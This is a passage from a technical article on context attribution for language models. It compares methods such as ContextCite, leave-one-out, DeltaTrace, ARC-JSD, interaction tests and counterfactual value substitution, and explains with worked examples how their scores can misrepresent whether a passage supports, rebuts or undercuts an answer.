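$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

Here $F$ is the answer's log-probability. The contributions are signed and add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the difference in $F$ between the real input $x$ and the reference $x'$.

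In *DeltaTrace*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) divide up this kind of difference more directly. They run the model once on the real prompt and once with the chosen tokens replaced by an end-of-text marker. One backward pass then splits the change in log-probability among the tokens. Because the shares add up, a passage's score is the sum of its tokens' scores. They interpret positive scores as support for the response and negative scores as opposition.

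They have hardly tested the negative scores, however. On Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace did best on 10 of 13 tasks in a deletion test that ranks tokens by their signed scores. A second deletion test sets negative scores to zero, and most tests of whether the method finds the right evidence also use only positive scores. The tasks mainly involve finding facts among distractors, following chains of facts and solving mathematics problems, so they provide little chance to check whether a passage with a negative score is evidence against the answer.

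**Divergence.** Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, introduced ARC-JSD, which removes one sentence at a time, as leave-one-out does. Instead of tracking the probability of the token that the model wrote, it compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens with and without the sentence. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average. It is 0 if they are identical and at most $\log 2$, or one bit. The score adds this up over the tokens of the answer:

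$$\mathrm{JSD}(c_i) = \sum_{j} \mathrm{JSD}\big(p(\cdot \mid C, Q, r_{<j}) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid C \text{ without } c_i, Q, r_{<j})\big),$$

where $r_{<j}$ is the part of the answer before token $j$.

Jensen-Shannon divergence is symmetric, so it doesn't show whether the sentence made the answer more or less likely. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 when sentences A and B are both in the context. Removing A lowers this to 0.1, and removing B raises it to 0.9. Leave-one-out on the log-odds scale gives 2.2 for A and −2.2 for B, while ARC-JSD gives about 0.15 bits for each.

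Li and colleagues tested how often the top-scoring sentence was the one people had marked as containing the answer, and reported an average improvement of about 10.7 percent over earlier methods. They describe the top-scoring sentence as the one that supports the response. That is a reasonable assumption for their question sets, where the marked sentences contain the answer, but it isn't safe when the context includes a passage like B.

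| Method | What the score is | Sign | Cost for one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | Weight in a linear fit to random deletions | Yes | 32 or more runs |
| Leave-one-out | Fall in log-probability without the passage | Yes | One run per passage |
| Shapley values | Average change when the passage is added | Yes | Many runs |
| Average attention | Mean attention weight | No | Almost nothing |
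| AT2 | Attention with a learned coefficient for each head | Possible, but hard to interpret | Under one run, after training |
| Gradient norm | Sensitivity to tiny changes | No | One backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | Share of the difference from a reference | Yes | Several backward passes |
| DeltaTrace | Share of the difference from a reference | Yes | Two runs and one backward pass |
| ARC-JSD | Change in all next-token probabilities | No | One run per sentence |

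### One passage with two signs

A signed score shows whether a passage made a particular piece of text more or less likely. Suppose now that B's trial was smaller than A's, and the model answers: "The drug works. One trial disagrees, but it was small." B makes the first sentence less likely. It makes the second far *more* likely, because without B the model would have no disagreeing trial to mention. The log-probabilities might look like this:

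| Attribution target | With B | Without B | Effect of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The drug works." | −0.36 | −0.11 | −0.25 |
| "One trial disagrees, but it was small." | −6.00 | −18.00 | +12.00 |
| The whole answer | −6.36 | −18.11 | +11.75 |

Log-probabilities add up across sentences, so a passage's effect on the whole answer is the sum of its effects on each sentence. A sentence that includes details from a passage usually depends on that passage much more than a short verdict does. The whole-answer score for B is therefore strongly positive, even though the model argued against B and B made the verdict less likely. A reader who took positive scores to mean support would wrongly conclude that the model relied on B to decide that the drug works.

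Conversely, a supporting passage can get a negative score. If the model writes "only one trial has found a benefit", a passage in the context reporting a second successful trial would make that sentence less likely and so get a negative score, even though it is evidence for the drug.

A passage can also raise the probability of a response without being a reason for it at all. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe a case in which Phi-3-mini refused to summarize a Wikipedia article about Tupper Lake, a place in New York. ContextCite traced the refusal mainly to a sentence about a Vietnam War protester who set himself on fire. The sentence gave no argument against summarizing the article, but the model avoided the sensitive subject. (The same logic lets ContextCite flag planted instructions, which score highly when they cause the output.)

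To find out which evidence favored the verdict, one should therefore use the verdict as the attribution target and score the sentences that discuss the evidence separately. In the example, B gets a negative score for the verdict and a large positive score for the sentence about the small trial. Together with the text of that sentence, these scores are good evidence that the model took B into account and argued against it. If the model had ignored B, both scores would have been close to zero.

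### When a summary comes before the verdict

Scoring the verdict separately works best when the verdict comes first. Models often summarize the evidence before giving a conclusion, and many now write long reasoning before they answer. The verdict then depends on the passages partly through what the model has already written.

Most attribution methods hold the earlier words of the response fixed. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), for example, describes forcing the tokens of the original response back into the context while computing each new probability. Liang and colleagues also keep the preceding response tokens the same in both runs. This keeps the comparison precise but hides any influence that passed through the earlier text.

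Cohen-Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with the answer "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." Deleting the year of birth from the context makes the first sentence much less likely, but it may have almost no effect on the second, because the model can still work out the age from the first.

The same applies to verdicts. Suppose the model writes "A careful trial found that blood pressure fell in patients who took the drug. The drug works." With that summary in place, deleting A might lower the probability of the verdict only from 0.95 to 0.94, or about 0.2 in log-odds. If the model had given its verdict straight away, deleting A might have lowered the log-odds by 2.2. The 0.2 correctly measures A's *direct* effect on the verdict. The *total* effect also includes how the verdict would change if the model had read a context without A and written a different summary.

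Fixed text can also refer to evidence that has been deleted. If the answer starts with "One trial disagrees, but it was small" and the experimenter deletes B, the model has to continue an answer about a trial that is no longer in the context. It may continue as if the sentence were accurate or as if it were a mistake, so B's score partly measures how the model handles this mismatch.

There are several ways to recover the indirect influence, each with a cost:

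- **Generate new answers without the passage.** Zhou and colleagues' removal test does this. It captures the total effect, but it takes repeated sampling and can miss small shifts.
- **Explain the whole response.** Liang and colleagues include the reasoning and the answer in one target, so the score covers what a passage contributed to the summary. As with B above, sentences that merely describe a passage can then dominate its score.
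- **Trace the influence in stages.** Cohen-Wang and colleagues also use AT2 to attribute a final response to the sentences of the reasoning before it. An investigator could then attribute those sentences to the passages. FlashTrace, the main method that Liang and colleagues compare with theirs, automates a similar idea by following importance back through the response repeatedly.
- **Ask for the verdict first.** This gives a clean measurement, but possibly of a different decision, since a model may reach another conclusion when it can't reason in writing beforehand.

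For an audit, the first option most directly checks whether the passage changed the outcome. The staged approach is more useful for finding out how it did so. For example, it can show that B led the model to write a sentence dismissing B, and that this sentence made the verdict more likely.

### Comparing a verdict with its rival

Even a verdict that comes first can have a misleading score, because its probability also depends on how likely the model is to give any verdict. Suppose the context includes a notice to be careful with medical questions. Without the notice, the model outputs "the drug works" with probability 0.6, "the drug doesn't work" with probability 0.2, and something else, such as advice to see a doctor, the rest of the time. With the notice, the first two probabilities fall to 0.3 and 0.1. Because the notice halves the probability of "the drug works", its score is −0.69 on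 the log-probability scale, as though it were evidence against the drug, even though it also halves the probability of the opposite verdict.

A contrastive target removes this effect by measuring the log-odds of one verdict over its rival:

$$\log \frac{p(\text{"the drug works"} \mid C, Q)}{p(\text{"the drug doesn't work"} \mid C, Q)}.$$

The ratio is 3 to 1 with or without the notice, so the notice's contrastive score is 0. For leave-one-out, the contrastive score is the passage's score for the first verdict minus its score for the second, here −0.69 − (−0.69) = 0. A positive score means the passage moved the model toward "works" *as opposed to* "doesn't work". This is much closer to what people usually mean when they say a passage supported a verdict.

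In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to mistakes that small open models made on standard tests. A model computes a raw score for each possible next token, then converts these scores into probabilities. The difference between two tokens' raw scores equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Tan and colleagues took the difference between the scores of the wrong token that the model wrote and a correct alternative, and divided it among the words of the prompt. They argue that comparing the two tokens removes calculations that both share and that are unrelated to the mistake.

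In one case, a user asked for a travel itinerary in the style of Shakespeare without any commas, and the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, used one anyway. Attribution scores were computed for the contrast between a comma and the word "and". In the larger Qwen3-4B, the word "commas" in the instruction had a clearly negative score, meaning it pushed the model away from the comma and toward "and", but in Qwen3-0.6B it did not. The instruction's negative score would be positive if the contrast measured preference for "and" over a comma instead.

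Finding a fair pair of tokens is difficult. Four language models proposed the first token at which an answer went wrong, and people checked the proposals that at least two of them agreed on. The alternative then had to put the answer back on a correct path when substituted for the wrong token. Only some failures passed all the tests:

| Type of task | Failures collected | Share with a clean contrast |
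|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% |
| Long tasks with tools | 300 | 17.0% |
| Mathematics | 91 | 40.7% |
| Writing code | 270 | 19.6% |

For three of the four types, Tan and colleagues could identify a likely cause in most of these clean cases from the scores of the input words alone. Many of the mathematical errors stayed unexplained, even after they traced the scores through the model's layers.

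A contrastive score is easier to define for verdicts than for open-ended answers, because an auditor can tell the model to choose from fixed labels such as "works" and "doesn't work". The rival to an open-ended answer can take many forms, and its wording affects the score. The score also leaves out any shift toward a third answer. For example, the notice about medical questions made the model much less willing to give a verdict, but its contrastive score was 0, so it is worth reporting the probability of "unclear" or a refusal as well. If the model writes a summary before the verdict, the contrastive score still measures only the direct effect, since both verdicts follow the same text.

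### What the standard metrics reward

Neither of the standard metrics tests whether a score identifies a passage's role in an argument. The top-$k$ drop depends only on the highest-scoring passages, so a method could get every negative score wrong without changing its result, as long as $k$ passages had higher scores. The linear datamodeling score also covers passages with negative effects, since they change the predicted totals. But if the target is the sentence "One trial disagrees, but it was small", a method has to give B a high positive score to do well, and that score correctly reflects the effect of deleting B. Trinh and colleagues observe that both metrics are based on removing text, so they can't expose cases in which removal is a poor measure of what a passage contributed.

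Li and colleagues' comparison with human-marked sentences comes closer to testing evidential roles, but those labels identify only the sentences that contain the answer. A suitable test would need contexts in which people had also marked which passages rebut the claim and which undercut the evidence for it. Even then, leave-one-out with a contrastive target would have trouble distinguishing undercutting from rebutting. Deleting B from a context with A and B raises an ideal reader's log-odds for "the drug works" by 2.2, and so does deleting C from a context with A and C. A method that predicted the effects of both deletions perfectly would therefore give the rebutting passage and the undercutting passage the same score.

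## Why undercutting evidence needs tests of passages in combination

Leave-one-out gives B (the opposing trial) and C (the notice about faulty instruments) the same score because it deletes each of them only from a context that contains A. Only B would still matter if A were missing, so to tell them apart, an experimenter also has to run the model on contexts without A.

### Four contexts for each pair

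Suppose a model must answer "works" or "doesn't work", and its log-odds match those of the ideal reader. A multiplies the odds by nine, and ln 9 = 2.197. The log-odds of "works" are then:

| Context | A paired with B | A paired with C |
|---|---|---|
| Neither passage | 0 | 0 |
| A alone | 2.197 | 2.197 |
| B or C alone | −2.197 | 0 |
| Both passages | 0 | 0 |

The columns differ only in the third row, and leave-one-out doesn't use that row to score B or C. It subtracts the value for A alone from the value for both passages, so B and C each score 0 − 2.197 = −2.197. The third row does affect A's score, which is 0 − (−2.197) = 2.197 when A is paired with B and 0 − 0 = 0 when A is paired with C. The only sign that C undercuts A is therefore A's score of 0, which A would also get from a model whose output didn't depend on A.

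Estimates that take less compute don't help with this. The algorithm in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* estimates the same leave-one-out values, although the number of runs it needs depends on the error the user will accept and not on the length of the context.

ContextCite's linear formula does use contexts without A. With two passages and all four contexts, and leaving aside the small penalty on large weights, the best weight for a passage is the average of its effects with and without the other one:

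$$w_B = \frac{(-2.197 - 0) + (0 - 2.197)}{2} = -2.197, \qquad w_C = \frac{(0 - 0) + (0 - 2.197)}{2} = -1.099.$$

C now looks like a weaker rebutting passage. A small opposing trial that cut the odds to a third would get the same score. A's weight is 2.197 when it appears with B but 1.099 when it appears with C.

More runs wouldn't correct this, since the fit already includes every possible context. No linear formula can exactly fit the combined effects of A and C. The best one is $0.549 + 1.099\,v_A - 1.099\,v_C$, which is off by 0.549 in all four contexts. For C alone, it predicts log-odds of −0.549, or a probability of 0.37 that the drug works, while the model gives 0.5. Even so, the linear datamodeling score over these four contexts would be about 0.82 out of 1, because the formula still ranks A alone at the top.

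Linear formulas did well in the tests by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, but those tests used news summaries and factual questions, where one sentence probably rarely discredits another.

### The interaction test

The interaction between two passages is the amount by which one passage's effect changes when the other is present. Writing $g$ for the log-odds, the interaction of A and C is C's effect with A minus C's effect without A:

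$$I(A, C) = \big[g(A, C) - g(A)\big] - \big[g(C) - g(\text{neither})\big] = -2.197 - 0 = -2.197.$$

B lowers the log-odds by 2.197 whether or not A is present, so the difference between its effects with and without A is −2.197 − (−2.197) = 0.

This suggests a general way to test for undercutting, by measuring the suspected passage's effect with and without the evidence it might discredit. If the passage lowers the verdict a lot when that evidence is present and hardly at all when it is absent, the model is treating it roughly as an undercutting passage. These separate effects can show which passage discredits the other, which the interaction alone can't do because it is the same number whichever passage one starts from. The table gives the separate effects for several passages that might accompany A.

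| Passage added | Effect without A | Effect with A | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, an opposing trial | −2.197 | −2.197 | 0 |
| C, faulty instruments | 0 | −2.197 | −2.197 |
| Even chance that the instruments were faulty | 0 | −1.350 | −1.350 |
| Swapped labels on the patient groups | 0 | −4.394 | −4.394 |
| A second, independent trial like A | 2.197 | 2.197 | 0 |
| A press release about A's trial | 2.197 | 0 | −2.197 |
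| D, the company history | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An auditor who already suspects a particular pair of passages needs only four runs. A few more runs can serve as a control, with C replaced by a similar notice about the instruments in an unrelated trial. If the verdict falls just as far, the model is reacting to any mention of faulty equipment rather than to the problem with A.

### The choice of scale

An interaction is a difference between differences, so it can appear or vanish when the scale of the outcome changes. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a statistics textbook, demonstrates this with 1,000 simulated observations in which two variables have additive effects on the logarithm of an outcome. A regression of the logarithm shows no significant interaction, but a regression of the outcome itself does.

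The same thing happens with two independent trials like A. Their interaction is 0 on the log-odds scale, but they seem to interact on the probability scale, where the second trial adds 0.40 by itself and only 0.09 after the first. The log-probability scale is misleading in a different way, because it gives A and B an interaction of 1.02 even though B is an ordinary rebutting passage.

Some interactions remain under any change of scale. *Interpretation of interaction* (2007), a review of the statistical literature, calls an interaction removable if some transformation of the outcome makes the effects additive. No transformation can make them additive if a treatment helps men on average and harms women. C's interaction with A isn't removable either, because C lowers the verdict when A is present and has no effect when A is absent. Any scale that keeps probabilities in the same order preserves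 both facts.

In real measurements, C by itself might lower the log-odds slightly, say by 0.1. A transformation could then in principle remove the interaction, but it would have to stretch the gap between −0.1 and 0 until it was as wide as the gap between 0 and 2.197. The resulting scale would be very hard to interpret, which the review warns against. For a verdict with a clear alternative, log-odds are the sensible choice, since independent evidence adds up on that scale for an ideal reader. A small interaction still deserves little weight, because a real model's log-odds may not add up this way even when the evidence is independent.

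### Copies of the same evidence

The press release and C have the same interaction with A, −2.197, but the press release has it only because it repeats A's evidence. The two can be distinguished by their effects without A.

Copies are common in real documents. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, examined questions about long reports, filings and papers, where a sentence often repeats a figure from a chart. For 19.5 percent of the questions in their main sample, a fact needed for the answer also appeared somewhere that the benchmark hadn't listed. They then hid the listed location from four models, keeping a copy in the input. Between 41 and 56 percent of the models' correct answers survived this but failed once every known copy was hidden. (These figures come from only 25 to 32 answers per model, on questions selected because they had copies.)

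They also ran ContextCite on one of the models. A listed passage with a copy elsewhere scored about a third as much as a comparable passage without one. All the copies together scored about as much as the uncopied passage, so the method had divided the credit among them.

Copies can also cause the interaction test to miss undercutting. Suppose the context contains A, the press release and C, and C discredits both A and the press release because they report the same trial. With A present, C lowers the log-odds from 2.197 to 0. C has the same effect without A, because the press release still supports the drug. The interaction between A and C is therefore 0, and the test can't distinguish C from a rebutting passage. Treating A and the press release as a single unit and removing them together reveals the undercutting, because C's effect is then −2.197 with the unit and 0 without it.

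The hard part is finding all the copies. Yuan and colleagues had a model write out the fact, search for passages that might repeat it, and check each one. Hiding the passages it accepted closed 78 percent of the gap between hiding one location and hiding every copy the annotators marked. But the search found only about 55 percent of the pages with copies. They add that even hiding every copy can't show which one the model read.

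### When a third passage restores the first

Passage E, the letter showing that the faulty instruments went to a different hospital, creates another problem. With A, C and E in the context, the ideal reader is back at 2.197. Leave-one-out gives these scores:

| Passage deleted | Log-odds afterwards | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A, the trial | 0 | 2.197 |
| C, the notice about the instruments | 2.197 | 0 |
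| E, the letter clearing them | 0 | 2.197 |

E scores as high as A, while C seems irrelevant. C still seems irrelevant when A and C are tested as a pair with E left in the context, because C's effect is 0 with or without A. An auditor might conclude that the model had ignored C, when it had taken both C and E into account.

Repeating the test without E gives an interaction of −2.197 between A and C. The three-way interaction is the difference between the two results:

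$$I(A, C, E) = I(A, C \text{ with } E) - I(A, C \text{ without } E) = 0 - (-2.197) = 2.197.$$

A positive value here means that E cancels C's effect on A. The calculation takes eight runs, one for each combination of the three passages.

In longer contexts, researchers usually average an interaction over many combinations of the other passages. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of such averages, which differ in how they weight each combination. The Banzhaf version weights all combinations equally. Averaging over contexts with and without E would give A and C an interaction of −1.099, as though C had partly discredited A. The average describes neither context, because C discredits A completely when E is absent and not at all when E is present.

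### The cost of testing combinations

A context with $d$ passages has $d(d-1)/2$ pairs, so 10 passages make 45 pairs and 100 make 4,950. One hundred passages also make 161,700 groups of three. Deleting every pair from the full context takes one run per pair, in addition to the runs for single deletions, and tests each interaction only with all the other passages present.

With a short context, an auditor could test every combination of passages and calculate every interaction exactly. Ten retrieved passages, for example, have only 1,024 possible combinations. A long document split into sentences has too many to test, so the auditor would need a shortcut.

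*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) presents a method based on the observation that only a few combinations usually matter. The method writes the model's output as a sum of terms, one for each combination of inputs. A term keeps its size but changes sign whenever one of its members enters or leaves the context. For A and C, the pair's term is 0.549 in size, which is exactly the error the linear formula made in each context. The deletions are designed so that each measurement adds many terms together in a known way. If few terms are large, many of these sums contain just one large term, and further deletions flip its sign in a pattern that identifies the combination. The technique comes from error-correcting codes, which recover messages from noisy signals.

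Earlier methods that list every combination stop being practical at about 20 inputs, while SPEX handles about 1,000. SPEX predicted the effects of random deletions up to 20 percent better than methods that score inputs one at a time. But with 100 inputs, it needs about 20,000 runs to find combinations of up to five. Someone interested only in pairs would do better to test all 4,950 pairs.

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut the number of model runs about tenfold with *ProxySPEX*, which relies on their observation that when a large combination matters, the smaller combinations inside it usually do too. ProxySPEX runs the model on random deletions, trains a set of decision trees to predict the results, and extracts the interactions from the trees. On two of the tasks, about 200 terms were enough to match the trees' full accuracy.

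Although C has no effect alone, undercutting fits this assumption because C's average effect isn't zero. The terms for A, for C and for the pair are all 0.549 in size. The notice about swapped patient groups is a harder case because A raises the log-odds by 2.197 without the notice and lowers them by 2.197 with it. A's average effect is therefore zero, and its own term disappears. Butler and colleagues report that decision trees do worse when the important combinations lack such smaller parts.

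ProxySHAP, which Thies and colleagues introduced, also learns from decision trees but extracts the interactions much faster. It had lower errors than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets of tables, images, text and other material. Its optional correction for mistakes in the trees becomes less reliable as combinations grow. For groups of two or more, the bound on the correction's variance grows with the number of inputs raised to one less than the size of the group. With 100 passages, moving from pairs to groups of three multiplies the bound by 100. This makes the correction harder to rely on when searching for cases like E without knowing which passages to test first.

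| Approach | Cost or accuracy |
|---|---|
| Every pair | 4,950 pairs for 100 passages |
| SPEX | About 20,000 runs for 100 inputs, for combinations of up to five |
| ProxySPEX | About a tenth as many runs as SPEX for similar accuracy |
| ProxySHAP | Lower error than ProxySPEX on 54 datasets |

These searches can find interactions that individual scores miss. In one example, GPT-4o mini got a trivial version of the trolley problem wrong about 92 percent of the time. The trolley was heading away from the five people, so there was no reason to pull the lever. Shapley values attributed the errors to the word "trolley", but Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) report in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* that replacing it with "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference. SPEX identified a combination of both uses of "trolley" with "pulling" and "lever". Replacing all four words nearly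 eliminated the errors.

The meaning of a detected combination still needs checking. Kang and colleagues found negative interactions between different parts of a dog in a photograph and interpreted them as redundancy. That interpretation is plausible for a photograph but would be wrong for A and C. A search can list candidate pairs, but someone then has to measure each passage's separate effect and read the passages.

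### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have tested whether interaction scores identify passages that people have labeled as undercutting. Kang and colleagues probably came closest, using questions for which people had marked the sentences needed to find the answer. SPEX recovered more of those sentences than the other interaction methods they tested, and in a context of 128 sentences, its top group of three matched the three that people had marked. But those sentences work together to provide an answer, and nobody labeled any sentence as discrediting another.

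Material for a direct test is starting to appear. *ArgGYM* (2026) generates formal arguments and asks models to find where each line of support fails and whether the attack is on a premise, an inference or a conclusion. Some of its problems include a counterattack that itself fails. The arguments are in abstract symbols, so a researcher would first have to turn them into ordinary passages. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction* (2026) includes cases where a statement that supported the correct answer is later withdrawn. In one, a rule gives candidate S priority, and once that rule is withdrawn, the candidate with the highest score should be chosen.

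A good test would compare labeled undercutting passages with rebutting passages, copies and irrelevant notices, using all four contexts for each pair. An interaction score that doesn't match the label isn't necessarily wrong. If C reports that A's instruments were faulty, but A still affects a model's answer as much as it did without C, the correct interaction for that model is 0, even though C undercuts A.

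## What a score near zero can mean

A score near zero means that deleting a passage hardly changes the answer. The model may have ignored the passage, but other explanations can fit just as well. Suppose A, the trial in which blood pressure fell, scores near zero for the verdict "works". The press release about the trial may still be in the context after the deletion. The model may have learned about the trial in training. Or it may have given A little weight because of C, the notice about faulty instruments.

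The table shows how each explanation would look in a model that otherwise matches the ideal reader.

| Why A scores near zero | Log-odds of "works" with A | Without A | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The press release repeats A | 2.2 | 2.2 | Delete both: the log-odds fall to 0 |
| The model learned about the trial in training | 2.2 | 2.2 | Delete every passage: the log-odds stay at 2.2 |
| C discredits A | 0 | 0 | Delete C: A's score rises to 2.2 |
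| The model ignored A | 0 | 0 | No specific test: rule out the others |

A's score is the difference between the two middle columns, which is 0 in every row. The log-odds themselves are more informative. They stay at 2.2 if A's evidence survives somewhere else, and at 0 if A has no force. (All this assumes log-odds scores and a verdict that comes first. On the log-probability scale, a passage can score near zero simply because the answer was almost certain anyway.)

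All these tests still leave a problem if the model learned about the trial in training. It may then give the same verdict from memory as it does from reading A, because deleting A doesn't remove what the model learned.

### Overlooked passages and copies

A model may ignore A because it doesn't treat A as evidence, or because it overlooked A in a long context. Giving the model A alone helps to tell these apart. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, does something similar for whole sets of questions. The same model answers the same questions with no evidence, with a long context, with a few retrieved passages, and with only the passages that the answer requires. The share of the available benefit that the model gets from the long context is

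$$\frac{S_{\text{long}} - S_{\text{none}}}{S_{\text{required}} - S_{\text{none}}},$$

where each $S$ is the score under one condition. Suppose two systems both score 0.60 with the long context and 0.90 with only the required passages. A system that scores 0.10 without evidence has obtained 63 percent of the benefit, while one that scores 0.50 without evidence has obtained only 25 percent.

In Xia's synthetic tests, models benefited less from evidence in a long input than from the same evidence alone. The measure describes groups of questions, not single answers. It also has no meaningful value when the required passages don't improve the score, which can happen when the model already knows the answers.

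Copies are easier to deal with in principle, because an experimenter can remove them all. Yuan and colleagues hid every copy they knew of. As a control, they covered random lines with the same total area. This changed only 4 to 10 percent of answers, so the large effect of hiding the copies didn't come from covering more of the page.

Misreading a zero can lead a system to withhold correct answers. A method called EVICT covers the region that a model cites and withholds the answer if it stays the same. Yuan and colleagues calculated the effect of this rule on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that reads images, assuming that it always cited the listed location. The rule would withhold 86 percent of the model's correct answers for facts with a copy present, compared with 16 percent for facts without copies.

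### When the model has trained on the passage

Trinh and colleagues tested what happens to attribution scores when a model learns the content of its context. They further trained three open models, Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, on cybersecurity texts. After this training, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions without any context rose from 42.2 to 76.6 percent, and Qwen3-8B's from 53.8 to 96.8 percent.

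The WMDP-Cyber++ test set has 1,987 cybersecurity questions. Each comes with six segments of text, three from the training collection and three from a collection left out of the extra training. GPT-4o rated candidate segments for relevance and rewrote the chosen six as one continuous document, with markers showing where each segment came from.

Trinh and colleagues tried four attribution methods: ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley. AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out with less computation. TracLLM splits the context repeatedly, continuing only with the highest-scoring parts. TokenShapley compares the model's internal representations of the answer and the context instead of measuring output probabilities.

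They also introduced four metrics, including the base-model context attribution score (BCS), which tests whether the original model needs the top-scoring segments to answer correctly. Suppose the full context raises accuracy from 40 to 80 percent. If accuracy is 60 percent with the top segment alone, that segment recovers half the gain. If accuracy is 70 percent without it, removing it loses a quarter of the gain. The BCS is the geometric mean of the two fractions, $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.25}$, or about 0.35.

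Cross-model context attribution consistency (CAC) compares a method's ranking of the segments before and after the extra training, giving most weight to the top-ranked segments. The attribution preservation score (APS) is the harmonic mean of BCS and CAC, so a method must do well on both to score highly. Source separation precision (SSP) is the share of segments a method correctly labels as part of the extra training or not. It covers only questions the model could answer without context after the extra training but not before.

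| Metric | Results across models and methods |
|---|---|
| BCS, for the top one to three segments | 0.13 to 0.70 |
| CAC | 0.34 to 0.56 |
| APS | 0.20 to 0.48 |
| SSP | 0.52 at best, where guessing gives 0.5 |

TracLLM had the highest BCS in seven of nine comparisons but some of the lowest CAC values. Even the highest CAC is modest, because two random orderings of six segments would average about 0.33 with the weighting used. Some of the disagreement may be noise. For example, TokenShapley's distribution of scores barely changed after the extra training, yet its CAC was only 0.42 to 0.46. The other three methods' scores shifted lower, as expected if the models now depended on the text less.

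A falling score can be correct. Deleting a passage matters less once the model has learned its content, and a method that predicts the effect of deletions should reflect this. But the lower score isn't evidence that the passage is irrelevant. Trinh and colleagues want attribution to capture the contribution of a passage's knowledge, wherever the model gets it from, while deletion measures only the contribution of its text.

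The SSP result also depends on rules that Trinh and colleagues added because attribution methods don't label sources. The rules broadly treat a low score as a sign that the model had already learned the segment, so they fail if a segment scores low for another reason, such as a copy elsewhere in the context. The correct labels record only which collection a segment came from, so a model may still have read a familiar segment in the context, or known the content of an unfamiliar one from its original training.

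### Changing a fact instead of deleting it

Editing a passage can reveal more than deleting it, because the context and the model's memory then point to different answers. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, call their version counterfactual value substitution. It works in three steps:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages. The experimenters find a number, usually a date, that appears in both the answer and the passages.
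2. They replace it with a false value throughout the passages, including the titles.
3. They ask the question again. If the model gives the false value, they label the claim contextual. If it gives the original value, they label it parametric, meaning that it came from memory.

Questions that already contain the value are excluded. In one case, the edited passages gave 1952 as the date of *Smokey and the Bandit*, but Qwen2.5-7B still wrote 1977, the correct year, and cited three of those passages. In another case, the model followed the edit and wrote that Apple released the first iPhone on June 29, 1967.

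The main test used 800 factual questions and six open models.

| Model | Parametric share of decided claims | Share of all records that gave both values and objected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 25.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 0.9% |

The parametric share generally rose with size among the Qwen models, but Llama-3.1-8B had a higher share than a Qwen model almost twice its size. The share also depends on how far the edit moves the date. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6 percent when the date moved by two to five years, 8.2 percent at the default of 18 to 40 years, and 16.3 percent at 120 to 200 years. Rejecting an absurd date is good judgment, so the share for large edits partly measures skepticism. The 4.6 percent is probably closer to how often the model would rely on memory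 when nothing looked wrong.

Small editing mistakes can matter just as much. Abbas and colleagues at first left the passage titles unchanged, so a model could read the original year in a title and appear to have remembered it. When they corrected this and dropped questions that contained the value, the rate for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 18.7 to 8.2 percent.

An auditor could use the same technique on A by changing its result from a fall in blood pressure to no fall. If the verdict flips, the model relied on A's text. If it doesn't, the model may have relied on memory, ignored A or discounted it because of C. The auditor should therefore delete C first and edit the press release along with A.

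### Repeating a passage while objecting to it

The last column of the table covers answers that fit neither label. When the edited passages gave 2029 as the year of the last season of *Jersey Shore*, Qwen2.5-14B repeated it but added that the dates seemed "unusually high" and might be an error. Abbas and colleagues call an answer conflict-flagged if the model gives both the false value and the original one and objects to the source. Qwen2.5-14B did this in 140 of its records, or 25.7 percent. It still did so in 7.9 percent when the edits changed dates by only two to five years, so absurd dates don't explain all of these answers.

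When a model follows the passage while objecting to it, Abbas and colleagues count the answer as contextual because it asserts the edited value. Leaving these answers out would raise Qwen2.5-14B's parametric share from 13.3 to 20.0 percent. Three people labeled 120 of the model's answers, and their majority label differed from the automatic one on 20. In 15 of those 20, the model had followed the passage while objecting to it, and the judges called the answer parametric.

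Both labels leave something out. The passage supplied the date, so deleting the passage would probably make the model much less likely to give that date, and the date would get a high attribution score. But the model didn't accept the passage as reliable. Scoring the model's objection as a separate attribution target would capture this, as scoring the sentence about a small trial did for B.

### Knowing a fact and using it

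Substitution requires a new answer for every edit, so Abbas and colleagues also looked for signals that need less computation. They tested these signals on the answers that the models gave from the edited passages. They measured each signal by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random parametric claim as more suspicious than a random contextual one. The AUROC is 1 for a perfect signal and 0.5 for guessing.

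| Signal | AUROC across the six models | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast with and without context, at the disputed value | 0.697 to 0.877 | 0.79 |
| The same kind of contrast over the whole sentence | 0.619 to 0.751 | 0.70 |
| Leave-one-out, largest effect of any passage | 0.541 to 0.667 | 0.61 |
| Entailment check | 0.452 to 0.553 | 0.51 |

Abbas and colleagues' best signal is how much the model's uncertainty at the disputed value changes when all the passages are removed. If the model was already confident of the date, the passages can't make it much more confident. Measuring over the whole sentence dilutes the change because only about one token in twelve carries the date. They attribute the weaker results of leave-one-out partly to copies of the same fact in other passages. ContextCite, which they ran only on Qwen2.5-7B, scored 0.507.

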